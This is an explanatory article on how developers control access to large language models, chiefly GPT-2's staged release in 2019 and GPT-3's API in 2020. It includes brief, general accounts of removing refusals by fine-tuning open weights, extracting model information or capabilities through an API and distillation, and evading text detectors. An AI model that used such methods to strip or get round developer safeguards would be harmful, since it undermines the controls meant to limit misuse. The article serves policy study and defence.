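# Staged release and API access limits for large language models, and how access to GPT-3 was loosened

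## What it means to release a language model

Staged release and API access limits are two ways for the developer of a large language model to control who can use it and what they can do with it. In a staged release, the developer makes the model, or a series of increasingly large models, available in steps and studies the effects between steps. To limit access through an API (application programming interface), the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send text to it over the internet, under rules it sets. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In 2020 it offered the much larger GPT-3 through an API, whose terms it loosened over several years. In 2026 developers are again restricting their strongest models, this time by giving different users different capabilities.

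These arrangements all depend on the difference between using a model and having a copy of it.

### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. It processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Given a series of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. A few hundred rounds produce a letter, a translation or computer code. Developers that sell access usually charge by the token.

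The model's weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, describes a model as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by neurons, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing the system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

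All that spending produces a set of files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology data, and a developer fine-tunes its own model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and someone who has the weights can also use it to remove those refusals.

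### What a downloaded copy allows

When a developer releases a language model through an API, the model runs on the developer's servers and customers do not receive its weights. A customer's program sends text to the servers, and they send text back. The developer can log this text, limit how much each customer sends, filter requests before they reach the model, and close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People who download it can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can also share copies, fine-tune the model, run it without any filter the developer shipped alongside it, and keep it permanently. Websites that host models can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but a motivated person can look for a copy that somebody else saved. A developer that finds a flaw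 can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Honest users want the same properties. A clinic can keep patient data in the building. A researcher can repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same model, whereas a company running an API can replace the model without notice. People who work in languages that no large company serves well can adapt the model themselves.

### The options in order

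Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the usual opposition of open and closed a false dichotomy. The standard classification of these options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and she based her gradient on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The table below combines her levels with the finer ones that Bengio and colleagues use.

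| Option | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | At most, read about the model | Gopher (DeepMind) | Nothing to take back |
| Hosted app | Type text into the developer's own site or app | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes |
| API | Send text from their own programs and build products on the replies | GPT-3 at its 2020 launch (OpenAI) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with their own examples, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
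| Gated download | Receive the weights, if the developer approves their application | OPT-175B (Meta) | Not from those who already have it |
| Open weights | Download the weights without asking | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | No |
| Fully open | Download weights, code and training data | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

The further down the table a release is, the easier it is for outsiders to audit and study the model, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. With releases higher up, Solaiman worries that power over the technology is concentrated in the few companies able to build it.

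The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Solaiman classifies BLOOM, a multilingual model from a collective of over 1,000 researchers, as fully open. Bengio and colleagues place it one level below that because its licence restricts how people may use it. Licences are also why "open-weight" is the better term for most models that people call open source. Meta's Llama licence has restrictive conditions, and Meta publishes the code for running the models but not for training them.

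Staged release is also an awkward fit. Solaiman gives it its own level, between private and hosted, but each stage is temporary, and the model ends up at another level when the schedule ends. She notes that GPT-2, her example, would count as downloadable today.

The gated download is the weakest of the restricted options. Approved users can share a login or a screen, or send the files to a colleague, and the developer cannot fully monitor any of this. Solaiman still considers the gate a useful barrier. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

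A developer can move a model down this table at any time, but cannot move it back up after releasing the weights.

### Information and tool

The best-known account of why the line falls there is *Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford. The paper starts from the observation that a trained model is both information, as a file that people can inspect, copy and send, and a tool that does work when a computer runs it. Developers who debated what to publish had mostly treated models as information and asked which pieces to hold back.

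Shevlane argues that withholding parts of a model works badly. With medical records, one can disclose some facts and keep others private. A model is more like a set of instructions with many good and bad uses, and no partial disclosure allows only the good ones. People get either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it however they please. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers, who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the code that produces text from it. Users were either stuck or able to find a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

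When a model is treated as information, the developer also cannot revoke what it has shared or stop the recipients from sharing it again.

Offering the model as a tool avoids both. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He calls the general approach structured access, in which people use the model at arm's length, under rules the developer can enforce and change. It needs controls on use (who may use the model, for what, and how often) and on modification and reproduction, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove the controls on use. By this standard, GPT-2 was a case of selective disclosure and GPT-3 was an early case of structured access.

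Researchers have tried to give developers the same control over copies on other people's machines. Some encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, and others make the weights so sensitive that any fine-tuning ruins the model. Shevlane surveys these methods and concludes that control over local copies is "an uphill struggle".

An API does not fully protect a model either. Outsiders used a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries as a defence, but a limit low enough to prevent a thousand queries would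 also block most customers.

One objection to structured access is that it lets a private company decide who gets what access. Shevlane answers that publishing a model would not give the public that power, because people could use the model as they liked but would have no say over how others used it. For that, governments or independent bodies would have to set the terms of access. This is a fair point about publication, but it defends structured access under public control, which mostly does not exist. *Structured Access* and Solaiman's gradient both describe choices that a developer makes about its own product, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes in proposing that regulators administer the tiers instead.

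### The Collingridge dilemma

Being able to withdraw a model matters partly because developers can't tell in advance what people will do with it. David Collingridge, of Aston University, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early in a technology's life, nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and costly. More thought at the start can't easily solve this, because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects only become evident once people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into economic life.

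Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how people use the model. Publishing could show the developer what people do with the model, but it may not learn much, since it cannot watch people run the model on their own computers.

An API eases both parts of the dilemma, because the developer can read the logs and act on what it finds, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. Once businesses have built products on an API, the developer can still cut them off, but doing so is expensive. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge had in mind. The developer also controls only its own model, and that control is much less useful if somebody else publishes a similar one.

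To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge favoured arrangements that people can adjust as evidence comes in. Staged release and API access are both attempts to create such arrangements.

### Available is not the same as usable

Not everybody can use the largest models, even after they are published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which is whether the developer has released a model, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. Access depends on resources (hardware and money), technical usability (the skill needed to use the model and whether it has a decent interface), and utility (for example, whether it works in the user's language).

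Their hardware figures, from early 2025, show how far the two can differ. Running Llama 3.1 405B locally in a compressed form takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000. Running it at the original precision, with the longest inputs it accepts, takes twelve, or $300,000. The open-weight DeepSeek v3 needs eight of a newer chip, for $256,000. These prices exclude servers, electricity and the staff to run the machines. Yet anyone could use the same Llama model through another company's API for $5 per million tokens sent and $16 per million received.

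A closed model with a free chat page may reach far more people than an open-weight model of the same quality, including more malicious people with few computing skills. People with money and expertise are the first to benefit from the extra freedom that open weights give.

Hardware costs are not a reliable safety measure, however, because people can rent the chips by the hour. Developers also distil large models into small ones, and Solaiman and colleagues mention a version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. One skilled person can put an open-weight model behind an easy interface for everybody else. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that hardware costs fluctuate heavily. If they fall, people who could not run a model when it was released will be able to run it later, when nobody can recall the weights.

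### Publication as the default before 2019

Few AI researchers had to weigh any of this before 2019, because the norm was to publish a model all at once when the paper came out. This was good for science because other groups could rerun the work, check it and build on it. Papers that come with code also get more citations. Three years after GPT-2, Shevlane still described it as common for research groups, including those inside large companies, to put their models on sites such as GitHub for anyone to download.

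Solaiman's timeline of releases shows openness as the trend until GPT-2. It begins in 2018, so it covers only about a year of that norm, and Solaiman does not claim it is exhaustive. Better evidence for the norm is that people at the time saw staged release as a departure from it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study by a researcher named Newman, who describes staged release as a complete contrast to the field's habit of releasing everything at once. The case study also records complaints that staged release could slow the field down and made a model harder for independent researchers to evaluate.

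Developers continued to release some language models openly after 2019. On Solaiman's timeline, models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) have generally stayed toward the open end of the release gradient, while larger ones, especially those from large companies, have tended to be closed.

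## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and said that it would not publish it. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It was more than ten times as large as OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and worked in much the same way. The novelty was the quality of its writing. Given a few lines about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a news story in which a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz explores the valley. But even on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

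OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages. It published the smallest of four versions, with the code for generating text and a technical paper. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

### Why OpenAI held the larger models back

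*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, gives the fullest account of the decision. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff had spent much of 2018 playing with the model, and that some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. The staff member recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on his laptop in an airport around the turn of the year, and realising how good the model had become.

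He also gave reasons that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. Staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to get used to withholding work before it really mattered. They also expected others to release similar models in the normal way, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the risks first. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a blog post about a related model and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications.

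So the decision was partly a precaution and partly a rehearsal. OpenAI was fairly open about this at the time, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

### Four models in nine months

OpenAI did not begin with a schedule. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, set out the full timeline and the evidence that OpenAI gathered along the way. (Irene Solaiman, who later devised the gradient of release options, worked at OpenAI at the time.)

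| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

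OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size of model and how much human help this took. It also looked at how people were using the first model, the demand for legitimate uses, and how soon others were likely to publish an equivalent. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter one, which made publishing easier to justify. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model led it to reconsider.

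The delay was also meant to give other people time to build defences and get used to doubting what they read. But OpenAI had little evidence to work with at first. Shevlane's senior source recalled that he was alarmed in April 2019 when a colleague pointed out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

Some of that research came from four outside groups. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still detect GPT-2's text after the model is fine-tuned. These partners got either the larger models or a secure way to query them, under agreements that took a long time to negotiate. The template agreement required a partner to send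 OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block the paper only on safety grounds. The template also tightly capped OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

OpenAI gave only four groups early access, and it chose them itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make this choice instead, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

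### How credible readers found the text

Solaiman and colleagues report that Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran two rounds of surveys on fake news written by GPT-2. In the first, the models continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, and Kreps and McCain picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Respondents found the selected texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article.

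In the second round, people no longer picked which stories to use, because a large spam or propaganda operation would probably not bother to. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three largest models, using the first sentence of a report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship as the prompt, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

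The last difference was not statistically significant, and Kreps and McCain concluded that the largest model was not significantly more open to misuse than the one below it. That conclusion is a little too reassuring, because they expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The largest model also produced more of the most convincing stories. Nineteen readers gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. A propagandist who can choose among many stories would care more about the best ones than the average. The surveys also covered only one news item, and they tested the models one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed.

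In their comments, many respondents noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall, though one objected that the article described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that the author might not be human.

### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI's first detector, from May, counted how often words and pairs of words appeared. In a test where half the texts were real and guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. These figures are for text generated by choosing each word from every word the model gave some probability. When the choice was limited to the 40 most likely words, the text was more predictable, and accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

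For the November release, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to detect text generated by GPT-2. It recognised the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy rose with the length of the text, passing 90% at around 70 English words.

A detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 that people wrote, so more than four in five of the flagged posts are false positives.

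The test result also depended on opponents doing little to evade detection. When OpenAI trained a detector on text generated with one method of picking words and tested it on text generated with another, accuracy could drop to about 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut an earlier detector's accuracy to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues also cite a study in which people found machine-written text especially hard to recognise when it was limited to the most likely words, although software detects that kind most easily. They drew no firm conclusion about automatic detection and expected websites to rely heavily on other signals, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address.

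### Extremist text and the search for real misuse

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury tested whether extremists could turn GPT-2 into a propaganda tool. They collected writing from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. The material ranged from the manifestos of mass shooters to speeches by the leader of Islamic State. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on each collection, then generated about 50 texts from each copy by asking it to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. Finally, they compared the vocabulary and topics.

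The outputs fell into clear ideological groups and quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, but they were not perfectly consistent. One text from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the subject of Islam, apparently because the shooter's manifesto used to train it quotes arguments to rebut them. In a small test, fine-tuning also made an existing detector much worse at spotting the text as machine-written. But the detector almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few positive results from one account could justify suspicion.

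This is good evidence that a small group could produce propaganda in its own style. The study did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, and the team had planned but not yet run its survey of experts and ordinary readers.

Meanwhile OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. Most of the people involved had little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May.

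How reassuring this is depends on who was likely to misuse the model. OpenAI sorted potential attackers into people with few skills, those able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state agencies. It considered the third group the most likely to have both the means and the motive, and said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. Monitoring public forums reveals almost nothing about such groups, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The monitoring therefore supports only the modest claim OpenAI made in November, that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought.

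Legitimate uses were easier to find. Grammarly published research on using GPT-2 to correct grammar, a tool called Deep TabNine completed programmers' code, and others used it for poetry, games and chatbots.

### How others caught up

Staged release only delays access if nobody else publishes an equivalent model, and in 2019 many people could build an equivalent of GPT-2. Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. The training text came from public web pages, and OpenAI had published the model's structure.

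Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, presented the first rival, Grover, in late May after about two months' work. They trained it on news articles, and users could steer its output by specifying a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. The team also turned Grover into a detector that recognised text from the Grover models with 92% accuracy.

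Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered his group only limited access to one of the smaller versions, without its weights. He thought withholding such models from researchers was more dangerous than sharing them, because researchers would have no defence ready when an adversary built one. He still held back the largest Grover model at first and gave it to researchers who emailed him. His only check on applicants was to search for their names on Google. The training code was public from the start, and the largest model became public in September.

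On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never used this type of model before. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him within a day and explained how propagandists might use the model, which moved Leahy but did not convince him. Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI. The researcher conceded that releasing this model would do little harm, but argued that laboratories would one day need to be able to delay releasing a dangerous system without ridicule, and that GPT-2 was an early chance to establish the habit. Leahy agreed at once and withheld his model. It later proved much weaker than the original, so his decision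 mattered mainly as a precedent.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. On standard tests of predicting text, the copy generally scored a little worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that could write in a requested style, such as that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

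All these groups used Google's computing service. Leahy got his share free and estimated it was worth $43,000. When his first allocation proved too small, the Google team that ran the programme offered him more. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, also free, but that covered ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train a copy for under $10,000. He said Google's motive was advertising, because code for training a large model is tailored to particular chips, and every GPT-2 copy trained on Google's own chips promoted them over Nvidia's. But the Google team asked the students to release their model quietly.

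Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face trained its own version and said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Nvidia published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model in August but did not release the weights. The Israeli company AI21 thought that people exaggerated the fake-news risk and doubted that suppressing the technology was feasible, but it held its model back out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue.

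Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to comply because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers, whereas nobody at a university can easily stop a student from publishing. The reasons companies gave for complying might not have held for several years, or for a model worth a lot of money. Someone at Hugging Face, for example, told him that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway.

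Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2. The dates in his chapter suggest just over six months, since the first open download of a comparable model came on 22 August, and CTRL followed in the seventh month after the announcement. Four months fits only if one counts Grover, whose largest version was available by email to anyone who looked like a researcher. By either count, a comparable model was available before OpenAI released its largest version of GPT-2, almost nine months after announcing it.

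### What the critics said

Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. It had briefed journalists before the announcement, and some researchers complained that reporters had tried the model before scientists could. OpenAI was moving away from non-profit status and raising money that year. Others thought it was presenting a routine advance as a breakthrough. One pointed out that GPT-2 beat the previous record on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points, which matches the scores in OpenAI's table (17.48 against 18.3, where lower is better).

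OpenAI replied to the last point that its concern was text generation, where staff saw a large jump in quality. Shevlane largely accepts this and calls GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for staged release, since other groups were only just becoming able to generate such coherent text. He also thinks the suspicion was hard to avoid, because a laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming credit for the capability, even if it doesn't mean to.

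The complaint about harm to science was better founded. Most researchers got each model on the same day as the general public, so they could not examine the larger ones or check what OpenAI said about them. OpenAI replied with the partnerships and the sample outputs, about 250,000 for each model and setting. A member of its policy team also told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no special insight into how someone might use the model to topple a government, so OpenAI consulted disinformation experts about that. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why so few AI researchers or disinformation experts got access. The restriction also backfired. Zellers's group and the Brown students built their own models partly because they could not study OpenAI's.

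Zellers's claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers is less convincing. Detectors only help if websites run them and readers care about the result. Shevlane suggested to him that publishing a generator alongside its detector was like handing the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that he wouldn't hand out the guns, but said researchers should get to study them.

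Critics doubted that GPT-2 posed much of a threat. Some said it was too unreliable to be useful to a propagandist, and others said anyone who wanted such a model could build one within a month or two. OpenAI had acknowledged the second point in February, claiming only that its approach would initially limit who could build one and give the field more time for discussion. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did.

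Events mostly supported the critics on the first point. A full-sized copy of GPT-2 had been online for more than two months when OpenAI published its final report, and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse. This suggests that the delay was not what prevented harm, at least among the people OpenAI could observe. The last stage also offered little protection. OpenAI noted that others had released larger models since August and said it was completing the plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

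### What a smaller model can reveal about a larger one

Much of the useful evidence about GPT-2 did not depend on publicly releasing any version of the model. Kreps and McCain surveyed readers on text from the largest model while it was still private, and OpenAI tested its detectors on the same model. The public releases showed which products people built and what they discussed on forums.

In the size comparisons OpenAI did make, smaller models did not reliably predict how larger ones would behave. Its tests for gender, racial and religious bias gave similar results for the two largest models, but the two handled other languages differently. The largest was more likely to answer a Bengali prompt in Bengali script, though not in coherent Bengali. Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on a small model's, but those trained on a small model's text did not work well on a large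 model's. Credibility scores rose more between the 355-million and 774-million models than between the 774-million model and the largest, so a straight line through the first two scores would have overestimated the third.

The behaviour of users is harder still to extrapolate. A spammer may ignore a model whose output needs heavy editing and adopt the next one because its output doesn't. In that case, the smaller model would appear safe until the larger one was released and misused. Releases were also only about three months apart, and OpenAI thought that building GPT-2 into a working malicious tool would be slow. Solaiman later wrote that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

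A staged release can still reveal things that nobody thought to test for. In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. OpenAI had worried about surveillance, but users discovered that they could pair CLIP with an image generator and steer the picture towards a written description. This use had not been a high priority for OpenAI, and its discovery informed the company's thinking about later releases.

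Staged release only limits how large a mistake a developer makes at once. If a stage reveals a problem, the developer can withhold the next model but cannot recall models it has already released. If criminals had started using the 774-million-parameter model in September, they would have kept it even if OpenAI had withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Size is also a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones. Everyone got the same model on the same day, including people writing poetry and people planning spam, and improvements that make a model more useful for writing generally make it more useful for fake news too. Small models can also do damage. David Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI considered safe to publish in February, to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Grover was better at fake news than GPT-2 because of its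 training data, so a rule based on parameter counts would not have accounted for the difference. Shevlane's contacts at OpenAI saw the problem, and one of them described the API the company used to offer GPT-3 the following year as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

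## GPT-3 behind an API, 2020 to 2021

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2, but its largest version had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 50 times as much text. It was also easier to use. On some tasks, developers had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 to get interesting results. With GPT-3 they could often just describe the task in the text they sent, add an example or two, and let the model continue the text. One example in OpenAI's paper gives an instruction to translate English into French, then "sea otter" with its French translation, then "cheese", which the model should translate as "fromage".

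Developers could give GPT-3 a new task by wording a request, without retraining the model, so they could use it on somebody else's server instead of needing their own copy. Shevlane calls models like this "pliable" and argues that pliability favours a single central service. GPT-3's size also favoured a central service. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, told Shevlane that running GPT-3 would take hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few people could have used a download.

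### A dull paper and a popular product

OpenAI deliberately released the GPT-3 paper quietly in May 2020, uploading it without a blog post, and the authors announced it on Twitter. A staff member, whom Shevlane gives the pseudonym Cameron, said OpenAI had held the paper back for months. Cameron linked the delay to worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Many people who worry about AGI fear that somebody will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe, and a striking paper could speed up the race to build it. Cameron admitted that a few months hardly mattered, and he found the wait nerve-racking because another group might publish first. OpenAI then released what he called "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, that didn't prominently feature examples of GPT-3's writing.

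The GPT-3 paper showed that making a familiar design much bigger produced new abilities, and anyone with enough computers could use that finding. Leahy thought publishing it was potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. He said most researchers had until then considered scaling silly, which had slowed progress.

The API began as an internal tool. OpenAI staff already chatted with GPT-2 through Slack, an office messaging service, and around January 2020 some researchers suggested building a proper service for the bigger models. They had noticed that they learned more about a model when more colleagues tried it. People soon realised that the service might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money helped its relationship with Microsoft.

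OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, an unfinished product for invited users. The first two months were free, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, companies such as Quizlet and Reddit had tried it before the launch, as had the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had studied extremist uses of GPT-2.

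GPT-3 received little public attention until mid-July 2020, when early users began to post their results. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets about GPT-3 from 12 to 22 July and found that the rate rose from almost none to around 900 every three hours. Less than two months after the dull paper that introduced it, access through the API had made GPT-3 one of the most hyped AI systems ever. The most popular tweets showed it writing working software. OpenAI's own researchers had been less successful at getting the model to write code because their prompts were worse, so the company learned about its own model from these users.

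Late in 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They did not criticise OpenAI in public, but many onlookers concluded that they had left because commercial pressure conflicted with safety, and usually cited the GPT-3 API as the example.

### OpenAI's reasons and Microsoft's licence

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, including its safety work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used them directly, but smaller ones could afford an API. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI said it could not predict how people would use the models, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with narrow access and broaden it over time.

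The second reason is a good one for offering an API but a poor one for withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have released them as well without leaving small businesses worse off. The other two reasons do explain why OpenAI withheld the weights, since anyone who had them could have sold a competing service or run the model without OpenAI's rules.

It is hard to say how much weight OpenAI gave to making money and how much to preventing misuse, because both led to the same design. Whether a company is charging for a model or policing its misuse, it needs to know who its customers are, measure what they use, and stop them from taking a copy. Shevlane describes the API as a strategy against misuse but says that it may have started as a business plan, with the protection as a bonus. According to Cameron, the tool became a product because people thought it would sell, which fits that reading,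 at least for the API's origin.

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and said it would use the model in its own products. It presented the deal as a way to "democratize" AI and said it wanted its AI platform to be available to everyone, including hobbyists. OpenAI (2020) described the deal the same day without using the word "exclusive". It told customers that their access through the API would not change, and said that tens of thousands of people had applied for access.

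An exclusive licence normally stops the owner from giving the same rights to others. According to Shevlane, nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft had the model itself as of early 2022. "Democratizing" GPT-3 therefore meant letting many people use it through products and an API that the two companies controlled. The API ran on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

### Getting in

Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for programmers, shows readers how to build GPT Answers, a small application that answers questions using a file of answers the developer provides. Developers had to pass a series of controls before the public could use an application like this.

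Developers first had to apply for access and wait. OpenAI's staff chose among them based on who they were and what they wanted to build. *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days*, by the start-up Flowrite, reports that OpenAI was still inviting people selectively four months after the launch. Knowing someone at OpenAI could help. Shevlane got access after asking a member of OpenAI for an interview. He also saw a researcher complain on Twitter about being left out, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer for access the next day.

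OpenAI also ran a free programme for academics. It too had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020, and OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation. One of Shevlane's interviewees pointed out that somebody could easily abuse such a programme by claiming to study fake news while running a fake news factory with the same account. OpenAI could learn something about an applicant's reputation and stated plans from vetting, but little about what they would do later or whom they would share the account with.

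Each account also had an API usage quota, and users had to apply to OpenAI to raise it. The quota limited large-scale misuse, such as generating spam, and made the model harder to copy by distillation.

OpenAI also limited the probabilities that users could see. The API could show GPT-3's probabilities for the next token, but by default only for the five most likely tokens. Shevlane presumes that this cap, like the first limit, was meant to hinder copying. Suppose somebody is training a rival model and a sentence begins "She poured herself a cup of". From ordinary text, the rival learns only that the next word was "tea". From GPT-3's probabilities, it might also learn that "tea" had a 50% chance, "coffee" 40% and "water" 3% (these figures are invented). It would otherwise need many sentences to learn how a good model ranks the alternatives. A full list would also show which words GPT-3 gave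 almost no chance. With only five, a copier gets less from each query, so they have to send more queries and reach the quota sooner.

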